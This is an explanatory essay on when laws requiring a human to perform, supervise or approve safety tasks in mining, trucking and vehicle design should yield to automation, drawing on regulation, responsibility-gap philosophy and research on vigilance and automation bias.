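# Automating work that the law reserves for people: mining, rail and other regulated industries

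## What does it mean for the law to require a human?

Many safety laws require a human to do a particular job. Depending on the country and the industry, a miner must examine the workings before a shift, a crew of a set size must ride on a train, or an inspector must check railway track by eye. A *legally reserved task* is any task that a law, regulation or licence requires a human to perform, supervise or approve. Legislators and regulators wrote many of these rules decades ago, when no machine could have done the work. Machines can now do some of it, which raises the question of when they should be allowed to.

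American surface coal mines are a typical case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory Safety Standards, Surface Coal Mines* (1971) requires a "qualified person" to test the air for methane, an explosive gas, at least once every operating shift in any building where the mine handles or stores coal, and again right before anyone welds there. The regulations define a qualified person as an individual, so a sensor cannot be one. That person must use a detector approved by the Secretary of Labor, and the air must contain less than 1 percent methane. A device therefore already does the measuring, and the regulations fix the limit. The human still has to walk in, choose where to hold the detector, and notice whatever else looks wrong. It is unclear from the text whether the drafters wanted a person to do those things or only wanted somebody competent holding the instrument, which matters to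 a mine that would like to install a permanent sensor on the wall.

### One rule, four readings

Suppose a quarry's trucks are subject to this invented rule: "A qualified person shall check the brakes before each shift." The quarry has bought sensors that measure brake pressure, pad wear and stopping force, and that can keep a truck from starting if a reading is out of range. Whether the quarry may use them in place of its mechanic depends on what the rule requires.

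It might be a *presence rule*, which requires a person to be at a place, whatever they do there. The sensors could then do all the measuring and judging, but the quarry would still have to keep the mechanic next to the truck. This is a strained reading of a rule that uses the verb "check", but a natural one for a rule about how many people ride on a train.

The most literal reading is a *performance rule*, which requires a person, here a qualified one, to carry out the task. The person may use tools, so a mechanic who reads the pressure off a gauge has checked the brakes. If the mechanic only presses a button and waits for a green light, that probably isn't a check by a person, though it is hard to say exactly where the tool became a replacement. Since watching for a green light takes no qualification, the word "qualified" helps a little in drawing that line.

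Under a *decision rule*, a person must make the judgement, even if machines supply the information. The mechanic can sit in an office 500 kilometres away, look at the readings for forty trucks, and release or hold each one, but the trucks may not release themselves. The weakness of this kind of rule is that it can lead to *nominal oversight*, meaning approval that meets the wording of the rule while the machine's output in effect determines the result, as when a mechanic approves forty trucks in two minutes.

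Finally, the sentence might require an *accountable office*, a named post whose holder is legally responsible for how the work is done. If "qualified person" means the quarry's chief engineer, and the engineer's duty is to ensure that proper checks happen, the sensors can measure, assess and release every truck without anyone looking at it. The engineer must be able to show that the system works, and faces the consequences if it doesn't.

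These readings can't be ranked by how much human involvement they require, because a presence rule permits fully automatic judgement but forbids remote work, and a decision rule does the opposite. Real rules also combine the readings. The methane test is written as a performance rule, but it also acts as a presence rule because the person has to carry a detector into the building.

### People named on purpose, and people merely assumed

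Some laws require a human only because their drafters never imagined anything else. *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates commercial trucking, describes one such rule. When a truck stops on an American highway or its shoulder, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or at least six flares in front of and behind the vehicle. The rule doesn't address whether trucks need drivers, but a driverless truck can't put a triangle on the road, so the rule effectively banned driverless trucking, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025).

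A letter to Google from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets design standards for American vehicles, is the best record of how far interpretation can fix this sort of accidental requirement for a human. In November 2015 Google asked the agency how a car with no steering wheel or pedals could meet standards written around a driver. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. NHTSA (2016) answered that for Google's design the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which meant the software.

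That left several problems unsolved. NHTSA agreed that no standard expressly required a steering wheel. It also accepted that certain controls need only be operable by the software, but it had no test for whether software can "operate" a control or "see" a warning light, so it could not conclude that the car complied. The brake standard calls for a "foot control", and the headlamp standard for a switch that works by a movement of the driver's hand or foot. A computer has neither, so no interpretation of "driver" could make the car comply with those provisions. NHTSA wrote that an interpretation cannot change the clear language of a provision, even if the agency thinks the result would be good policy. In such cases it has to rewrite the rule or grant an exemption.

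A decade later, NHTSA was still rewriting its rules. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed to drop the wiper and defroster requirements for automated vehicles without manual controls, reasoning that these systems exist to let a human driver see out. This is the right way to assess an accidental requirement, by finding out what purpose it served and whether anyone still needs it.

The coal mine's "qualified person" is harder to classify. To be certified by the federal route, which also makes someone a qualified person for methane tests, an applicant needs two years' experience at a coal mine or the equivalent, and must demonstrate that they can test for methane and for lack of oxygen. These criteria separate trained people from untrained ones without comparing people with machines, so the requirement seems intended to ensure competence, and its restriction to humans seems accidental.

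The same regulations, though, let a machine replace a person's test in one place. In the tunnels under coal stockpiles, someone must make an extra methane test before anyone switches on or repairs electric equipment, unless there is a continuous monitor. The monitor must give a warning at no more than 1 percent methane and cut the power at no more than 2 percent, or if the monitor itself stops working properly. Since the drafters did think about machines, they may have wanted a person everywhere else, but it is also possible that the monitors of 1971 suited tunnels and little else.

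How freely a regulator or court may read the words depends on whether lawmakers meant to require a human. If they did not, reading "driver" to cover software carries out the rule's purpose. If they did, the same reading defeats the rule while appearing to apply it.

Whether the law requires a human deliberately or by accident affects who owes an ethical argument. A deliberate requirement reflects somebody's judgement that a person was needed, so anyone who wants to drop it should explain why that judgement was mistaken or is out of date. An accidental requirement reflects no such judgement, but it can still have value. A driver who is on board to set out warning triangles can also smell smoke or help an injured motorist, which benefits other people on the road even though the rule wasn't written for that purpose.

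### Fixing the method or fixing the result

*Prescriptive regulation* specifies the method to be used, such as a visual inspection twice a week. *Goal-based regulation* specifies the safety result and leaves the method to the operator. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that these labels are used inconsistently. They describe "performance-based" as a name both for standards that set an outcome and for requirements that a firm run its own safety-management system. A performance rule, in the sense used above, instead requires a person to carry out a task. Presence, performance and decision rules are all prescriptive, because "a person must do it" specifies a method. An accountable office can exist under either prescriptive or goal-based regulation.

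Prescriptive rules are easy to enforce because an inspector can see whether the mechanic signed the sheet. Goal-based rules are more demanding, since the operator has to analyse its own risks and the regulator has to be able to tell a good analysis from a bad one. A small firm may not employ anyone who can do such an analysis.

American mining law is heavily prescriptive. In *Regulatory Issues for Automation in U.S. Mines*, Snyder (2022) suggested that this is partly because mine operators have no absolute duty of care, only a duty to meet the regulations, so the regulations have to spell everything out. Snyder, an engineer at the federal institute for occupational safety research, added that the regulations date from a time when equipment was hard-wired and a person worked the controls by hand.

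New South Wales takes a less prescriptive approach. Mining companies there must eliminate or minimise risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the law also places duties on company directors, workers, and the designers and suppliers of equipment. Burns (2022), writing as the state's chief inspector, explained in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation* that a mine need not notify the regulator before it brings in autonomous equipment, and that the regulator does not approve such equipment. The regulator can prohibit the equipment if it fears a serious risk to workers. The law still requires every mine to write a plan for managing the hazards of its roads and vehicle areas, and lists what the plan must consider. Despite this freedom, Burns counted only one open-cut operation in the state with a modest fleet of autonomous haul trucks, at a time when such trucks were in widespread use in Western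 Australia's iron ore mines.

A regulator can also turn a prescriptive rule into a goal-based one, as NHTSA is trying to do with the foot-control requirement that blocked Google. NHTSA's June 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, describes a proposal to drop the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the existing limits on stopping distance. NHTSA (2026) later gave the public 30 more days to comment.

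A rule that drops the required method and keeps only the required result can miss part of what the person did. A stopping distance measures only whether a car can stop once braking is triggered. The old standard could leave the decision of when to brake to the driver. NHTSA acknowledges the gap and says it is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave on real roads. The same problem can arise wherever a regulator replaces a person with a target, because the person may have been supplying results that nobody wrote down.

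### Waivers and the equivalence test

Rewriting a rule takes years. In the meantime, a regulator can grant a *waiver*, which is permission to depart from a rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. US agencies also grant "exemptions", which in trucking last longer than waivers. The applicant normally has to pass an *equivalence test* by showing that the replacement is at least as safe as what it replaces. In trucking, the FMCSA must find that operations under an exemption would likely be at least as safe as they would be without it.

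The warning triangles show both devices in use. In December 2024 the FMCSA (2024) refused a request to let all driverless trucks use lights on the cab instead, because the application gave too little detail about the lights and the limited data did not support equivalence across the whole industry. In October 2025 it gave the driverless-truck company Aurora a three-month waiver. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) required the lights to flash for the entire stop and Aurora to answer the agency's questions about its data. The agency kept renewing the permission, and a five-year exemption followed in October 2026. Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that autonomous trucking companies welcomed the exemption.

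Aurora told the FMCSA that during the first waiver 34 trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles, with no collision while a truck was stopped on the road with its beacons on. But the beacons were on for just under ten hours in total. One would expect no collisions in that time with either beacons or triangles, and quite possibly with no warning device at all, so this record is very weak evidence that the beacons work. The case for them had to rest on two studies from 2022, one sponsored by the driverless-vehicle company Waymo and one by Aurora itself.

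Cruz (2026) reports in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* that the FMCSA decided the studies and test data, together with the conditions it attached, were enough. An association of owner-operator truckers objected that the evidence did not cover the real range of weather, light and traffic. Other groups worried about curves and hills, which looks like the stronger complaint. The old rule has special instructions for a truck that stops within 500 feet of a bend or the crest of a hill. A person can walk back around the bend and put a triangle where the next driver will see it, but a light on the cab can't be moved there. Triangles also have drawbacks, because they blow over and somebody has to step out beside moving traffic to place them.

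Whether a regulator grants an exemption can depend heavily on what the legal test compares. In July 2026 NHTSA gave the robotaxi company Zoox the first exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls, based on a finding of equivalent *overall* safety, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Under that test, a safety gain in one area can offset a loss in another. American mining law instead requires a new practice to give miners "the same measure of protection" as the current one. Snyder argued that in practice this test has been reduced to comparing equipment against technical criteria, and that nobody had evaluated whether miners end up safer.

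A worse, underlying problem is that no one ever measured how safe the old equipment and practices were. An applicant can't show that a sensor equals a human inspector if the inspector's miss rate is unknown. Snyder suggested letting a replacement qualify by matching existing practice or by reaching a stated safety integrity level (an engineering grade for how reliably a safety function works when needed), "whichever is less". That would give applicants a target they can calculate, but it would also allow some replacements that are less safe than the people they replace.

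### Two ways to do wrong

The ethical question has two halves. When is it wrong to remove the person, and when is it wrong to keep one there?

If the beacons warn traffic as well as triangles do, a rule that sends a driver out at night to place triangles endangers the driver only to satisfy its wording. If the beacons are less effective, someone in a following car may die because nobody walked back around the bend to place triangles. Keeping a human in the system can also endanger others. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a passenger who accidentally steps on a brake pedal that overrides the driving software creates a safety risk. Google made much the same argument to NHTSA ten years earlier.

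Deaths caused by requiring a person are easier to see than deaths caused by removing one. When a worker dies doing a task that the law reserves for people, the worker is identified and an accident report describes the task. When someone dies because nobody was there to notice a hazard, investigators can only guess what an absent person would have noticed. But accident reports also leave out the workers who are alive because a machine took over a dangerous job, so the record can understate the benefits of automation as well as its harms.

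A regulator can also change the kind of rule, rather than choose between a human and a machine. If a wall sensor replaces the miner's visit to the coal-storage building, the miner no longer has the chance to notice anything else there. But a manager could still judge the readings from an office and be legally responsible if the building exploded.

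## What reasons are there for reserving a task for a person?

The simplest reason to require a person is that people do the task better than machines. This reason no longer applies once a machine outperforms them, but other reasons have little to do with accuracy. One way to separate the two kinds is to imagine a machine that makes fewer errors than the qualified person at the reserved task, and ask whether each reason still holds.

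Such machines exist in some fields. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Huq cites work by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, who found that using a forecasting tool instead of judges' decisions could halve the rate of repeat offending among people charged with domestic violence and released, from 20 to 10 percent. Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

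### Situations nobody foresaw

Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in a mine or on a railway. A person can respond sensibly to a problem that isn't on the list and a machine can't, so a person should do the task, or at least be close enough to step in.

One reason to reserve a task for a person is that people may handle unforeseen situations better than machines. A machine's higher measured accuracy doesn't settle this, because engineers measure error rates on situations that somebody thought to test. A sensor that beats a mechanic on ten thousand recorded brake faults may still miss a fuel leak. The argument would fail if the machine also did better in unforeseen situations, but no planned test can show this directly, because planning a test means foreseeing the situation. The best available evidence is a long record in varied conditions. People sometimes panic or misread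 what they see, so supporters of reserving the task for them need evidence too.

The second premise is also weaker than it used to be. Huq wrote in 2020 that the prediction tools of the time found correlations and were poorly suited to questions about causes, but that this might change in less than a decade. General-purpose AI models can now reason about situations that their developers never listed, but that doesn't mean other automated devices, such as brake sensors, can do the same.

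Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the related argument that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and might never be. They also argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. But they accept that some matters, such as the weather, may be easy to reduce to numbers. The methane level in a coal-storage building is much more like the weather than like a person's life, so their argument gives little support to the mining rule. It applies better to an official deciding whether a family should lose a benefit.

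If the unexpected thing would show up in the data, this reason supports a decision rule, and the person can work from an office. If someone would have to smell or hear it, the reason supports a presence rule, or a performance rule that brings the person to the spot.

### A second check

A human inspector can be worth keeping even if a machine finds more faults. Suppose a quarry's trucks develop 1,000 brake faults over several years. The sensors miss 10 of them, and the mechanic, working alone, would miss 100. If either one can hold a truck, and the mechanic's misses are independent of the sensors', only about one fault will go undetected. This argument applies when every checker misses something, the two checkers tend to miss different things, and the second check costs less than the harm it prevents.

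But if the mechanic has the final say and can release a truck that the sensors have held, about 100 faulty trucks get out, ten times as many as with the sensors alone. Huq's evidence against human backstops is mostly about this arrangement. He cites research in which probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool and made the whole system less accurate. He also points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court stopped treating the sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005. That example is weaker because, as Huq concedes, a disparity isn't necessarily an error. None of this evidence counts against a check in which the person can only stop the truck, though that kind of check does produce more false alarms.

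The premise most likely to fail is that the person and the machine miss different things. A crack inside a brake part may be invisible to both, and a mechanic who has already seen the machine pass the part may stop looking. Solove and Matsumi, who want people to keep deciding about other people, nevertheless say that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. So this reason supports a performance rule under which the person does the check without seeing the machine's answer, but not a rule that the person sign off on that answer. A second machine of a different design could also provide the second check, unless the two machines share sensors or training data and so make the same mistakes.

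### The power to stop work

A mine loses money when it stops, so its managers have a reason to treat a doubtful safety reading as safe. A worker who would die if the managers were wrong has a reason to treat it as a warning. A machine has no such stake, and its owner chooses its settings, so a person who is at risk should have the power to stop the work.

Making a machine more accurate doesn't protect workers if the owner ignores its readings or raises the alarm threshold. But the law can give a machine, as well as a worker, the power to stop work. The methane monitor in a coal-stockpile tunnel cuts the power automatically, regardless of what a manager wants. If a measurement captures the hazard, a fixed limit may withstand pressure from management better than a worker who is afraid of being fired. A worker's refusal is still valuable when no measurement captures the hazard, such as when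 a mine roof sounds wrong.

However, putting people in danger so that they have a reason to object to it would be strange. If automation removes everyone who was at risk, people have much less to refuse. This reason therefore supports a decision rule, with legal protection for the person who refuses. It supports a presence rule only where other people are in danger and someone has to be there to notice the danger.

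### Somebody to hold responsible

When a machine hurts someone, people want to know who is to blame. A *responsibility gap* is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea with an argument about machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
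2. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything that a learning machine will do.
3. So, for some of what it does, neither of them had enough control, and it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the maker is. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning while in use. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve, and nobody wrote the particular instruction that stranded the executive.

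Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and a system that makes its own choices will make some that they never intended. The officer ordered the aircraft into action but didn't choose its targets. The machine can't suffer in any way that would count as punishment. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control fully but isn't a fit subject for punishment. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

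This argument holds even if the machine is more accurate than a person. If an autonomous weapon committed fewer war crimes than soldiers do, there would still be nobody to put on trial for the ones it committed.

It is less clear that the argument supports reserving tasks for people. If responsibility requires control, adding a person who has no real control doesn't close the responsibility gap. Matthias says that human supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than the supervisor or acts too fast, and that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow thinks that human approval of each attack would work for a while, until the speed of combat made it a handicap. Even then, a pilot who uses a computer to label the targets is relying on its judgement. So the argument supports a performance rule, or a decision rule that gives the person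 enough time and information to disagree, but not nominal oversight.

A haul truck also differs from a bomber. If its software changes only when engineers install a tested update, the truck is closer to Matthias's ordinary machine with a manual, though the engineers may still be unable to explain everything a trained neural network does. Most deaths in industry are accidents. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war leave nobody to blame, but objects to a weapon for which this is typical.

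### Critics of the gap

Some philosophers, including Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit subject for blame, then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand that someone be. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly hold that some harms are blameless and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

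Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that such gaps may exist but doubts that they matter much. For example, an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate what might go wrong is plainly to blame if it injures bystanders, even if the engineer couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do. Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy never excuses carelessness or malice, so a gap could open only where everyone took proper care. The threat of blame, lawsuits and punishment would therefore still deter people from acting carelessly or maliciously.

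This is a good answer to the worry about deterrence, but it doesn't cover the usual situation in a mine. Königs sets aside cases in which many people each contribute a little to the harm, and assumes that one engineer designed, built and operated the vehicle. A driverless mine truck may have a manufacturer, a software supplier, a mine operator and a remote controller, each of whom can blame the others. Carelessness may still be blameworthy in principle, but someone has to find and prove it.

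Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that, given what “responsibility” and “gap” mean, it makes no sense to accept that there are responsibility gaps and be indifferent to them. That seems to be mainly an objection to the label, since Königs could call the same situation an absence of responsibility and make the same argument.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps in responsibility for tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People who make such choices may suffer for it and be blamed unfairly. A machine doesn't suffer, so handing it the choice can spare people that burden, but only if they accept that nobody has to answer for the outcome. Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose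 the habit of moral judgement. Few safety inspections involve tragic choices, because they deal with factual questions such as whether a truck's brakes work. Deciding which patients get scarce treatment is much closer to a tragic choice.

If the aim is to have someone who answers for harm, the best fit seems to be an office whose holder is accountable for it. Danaher describes a European Commission report that distinguishes several gaps in responsibility: there may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody to blame, nobody to pay compensation, or nobody with a duty to prevent the harm. A mine manager can explain what happened, arrange compensation and have a duty to prevent harm, even if nobody deserves moral blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts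 responsibility for what the machines do. Kiener (2022) considers more generally whether people can close such gaps at will.

Sparrow objected that it is unfair to punish someone for what they couldn't control. It is less unfair if a manager accepts the post voluntarily, but only if the manager can also refuse to deploy the machine. If the manager lacks that power, or if a worker is required beside the machine but can't affect what it does, the role may only provide someone to blame.

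### Meaningful human control

Another response is to ask what kind of control people need. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into a philosophical theory in 2018. They argued that having a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because the human may do nothing except push a button when a light comes on. They also argued that a human doesn't have to approve each action as it happens. The theory sets two conditions instead.

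The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. These must be human reasons, but they can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as to the operator. If the facts changed in a way that gave those people a reason to act differently, the system's behaviour would have to change too. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* applies this condition to cars that can switch between human and automated driving.

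The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that others may legitimately hold that person morally responsible for those effects.

In an invented example, a mine's driverless trucks detect people by the radio tags on their helmets. Every worker wears a tag, and in two years no truck has hit anyone. Then a visitor without a tag steps onto the haul road. A truck should stop because a person is in the way, but these trucks respond only to tags. They therefore fail the tracking condition, and they were already failing it during the two years in which they hit no one.

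Tracing may fail as well. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the trucks detect only tags, but doesn't know that the mine allows untagged visitors. The manager knows about the visitors but thinks the trucks can detect them. If neither can learn what the other knows, nobody understands what the system might do in this mine. Having a controller watch forty trucks on a screen doesn't solve the problem, and a passenger in the cab might not have time to react. It would help if the supplier explained the tags to the manager, and the manager then banned untagged visitors or insisted on another sensor.

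A low error rate doesn't show that either condition holds, so this reason still applies when the machine is more accurate. It supports having an accountable post whose holder understands the system, and a rule for deciding where and when to run it, but it doesn't require anybody on the truck. It also has an acknowledged limit, which is that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things if the people controlling it want terrible things.

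### Respect for the people affected

Someone whose liberty or income depends on a decision is owed respect, which includes a chance to be heard and an explanation. Only a human can listen and explain in the way that respect requires, so a human should decide. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score could not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

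Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. People already shape a machine's decisions by designing it and choosing its data, so such a right can only mean that a human must step in after the machine has classified someone. Accuracy doesn't justify that right, since machines often make fewer errors at the tasks both can do. Dignity doesn't justify it either, because a hurried official who dislikes someone may humiliate them more than a computer would. A criminal court can also baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm can. The hope that a human will show mercy isn't enough, because nobody has a right to mercy.

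Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a tool whose overall performance people can challenge in court and improve. The hardest case for this view is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that a right must be judged by its effect on everyone. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers wrongly raise those grades, the appeals increase the number of errors.

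Good average performance doesn't help Taylor much, because she knew something that wasn't in the database. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge such decisions, in addition to regulation of the system as a whole. That seems to address Taylor's case better than either a human decision for everyone or a more accurate tool with no appeal. Huq also admits to having no complete reply to the view that a state is legitimate only if citizens take part in decisions about them. Anyone who holds that view will still want a human decision, however accurate the machine is.

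This reason supports a decision rule for courts, benefits offices and perhaps health insurers. It barely applies to checking brakes or testing for gas, because nobody is being judged. In Sparrow's broader version, respect for enemies requires someone to answer for killing them. Königs replies that the best way to respect people's lives is to avoid killing them, which might require using the machine, and extends this reply to self-driving cars and robots at work.

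### Workers' jobs

When a machine takes over a reserved task, the person who did it may lose wages, a skill that took years to learn and a place in a community. These losses matter morally, so preventing them is a reason to keep a rule that requires a person to do the task.

Protecting workers from the loss of their jobs becomes a more urgent reason to reserve a task as machines improve, because employers will want to use the machines sooner. But the loss alone does not justify the rule, since redeployment, retraining or a share of the savings could protect the worker without preserving the task. Workers have good reason to be cautious about such offers, because the legal requirement gives them bargaining power now, and once it is gone they may have only a promise. A union can reasonably want the compensation settled before the requirement is removed.

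Arguments for protecting jobs often come with claims about safety. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on human medical judgement. The union's members would benefit if patients listened, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. An employer who says a machine is safer also stands to save on wages. It makes sense to check each safety claim on its own evidence.

Concern for jobs can support a presence rule or a performance rule. A decision rule protects fewer jobs, because one person in an office can replace many in the field. Where the work is dangerous, a presence rule protects workers' livelihoods by keeping them exposed to injury.

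### The duty to remove people from danger

A rule that keeps people in dangerous places needs a justification as much as an exemption from it does:

1. Requiring someone to work near explosive gas, harmful dust, loose rock or moving vehicles imposes a risk of injury, illness or death.
2. It is wrong to impose that risk if a less dangerous arrangement would bring the same benefits.
3. A machine, perhaps with a person supervising from a distance, would bring the same benefits.
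4. Therefore it is wrong to keep the rule.

People who argue for human involvement dispute the third premise, which can be false even if the machine is more accurate at the named task. But the case for removing people can also succeed when the machine is slightly less accurate. Suppose that sending inspectors into an area kills one inspector every ten years, and that a machine would miss enough faults to kill one additional worker every thirty years. More people would die if the inspectors stayed, and a regulator who looked only at the machine's missed faults would overlook this. The number of deaths may not be the only consideration, since it also matters whether the additional victims would be trained workers who knew the risk or passengers who didn't.

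One objection is that inspectors accept the danger and are paid for it. That may make it permissible to let volunteers do the work, but it is a much weaker reason for a law that requires somebody to do it, especially in a town with few other jobs. A more practical objection is that machines break down and people have to go in to repair them, sometimes after conditions have become dangerous. This doesn't defeat the argument, but an employer should count the hours people will really spend in danger instead of assuming there are none.

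A stronger position is that firms have a duty to use a machine when it is clearly safer. If the law only permits automation, workers will continue to be hurt at firms that can't or won't buy the machine. In New South Wales, the general duty to reduce risk where reasonably practicable might already require some mines to automate. The difficulty is cost, because a small quarry that has to buy the machine might close and leave its workers unemployed.

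Of the four kinds of rule, this argument is strongest against presence rules and performance rules that require the person to go to the hazard. Such rules are easier to justify if someone on site would protect people by noticing or doing something that no available machine can. Wanting someone to blame doesn't justify them, because a manager can be responsible from an office. Wanting human judgement doesn't justify them either if the judgement depends on readings that can be sent elsewhere.

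Automating a mine can change who is being protected. A gas test before a shift protects the people about to start work. If machines dig the coal and nobody else goes in, the person who enters to do the test may be the only one an explosion could kill. A repair crew that has to enter still needs the test, but having a machine do it before anyone goes in may protect them best.

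## Does a required human catch the machine's mistakes?

Lawmakers who require a person to stay beside a machine usually assume that the person will notice when it goes wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1940s. People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but often far fewer than they would if they did the task themselves.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) explained why an operator who monitors an automatic system may be poorly prepared to take over from it. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. An operator who only watches gets out of practice at controlling the plant and lacks an up-to-date sense of what it is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes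 before their shift to get that sense. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

Bainbridge also thought that monitoring the machine could be "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it is odd to ask a human to judge the computer's decisions. The objection is strong when the person can only redo the machine's reasoning, but weaker when checking a decision is easier than making it. A mechanic who can't measure brake pressure as precisely as a sensor can still see a cut brake line.

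### Watching for rare faults

The longer people watch for something that rarely happens, the less likely they are to notice it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, Norman Mackworth's early experiments showed a clear decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so a rule that mainly tells the supervisor to stay alert may not prevent it.

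*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested how well people catch hazards that a simulated self-driving car misses. For 40 minutes, 22 young adults watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections, which the car's automation could not detect, and pressed a button when they saw one. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also reacted more slowly and found the job stressful.

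The study was small, and later results are less clear. *Mind the road*, another simulator study, found no significant overall change in hazard responses over time. But responses slowed slightly when the car drove itself and stayed about the same when people drove.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may become worse at telling a hazard from a harmless event, become more reluctant to report doubtful cases, or stop looking. The remedy probably depends on the cause. Rest might help someone who has become worse at telling the difference, but a worker who is reluctant to report may need a promise that false alarms won't be punished.

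This evidence applies to only some reserved tasks. A controller who watches forty driverless trucks on a screen all night is much more like Mackworth's subjects than a miner who carries a methane detector through a building for ten minutes, because the miner is doing something the whole time.

### Agreeing with the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect people who are wide awake, especially if they are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but less well when they had other work to do at the same time, as most supervisors do.

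One of the clearest experiments comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

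The system was not a real product, and it was wrong 12 times in 40, which is much worse than anything a regulator should approve. The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Readers might have become suspicious of such a poor system, so they might trust a better one even more. But they also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes, so they might have been less careful than in practice.

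Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 percent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3 percent without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 percent as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, one or two experts who were unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could explain the difference.

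Showing people the machine's reasons may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from the bad advice.

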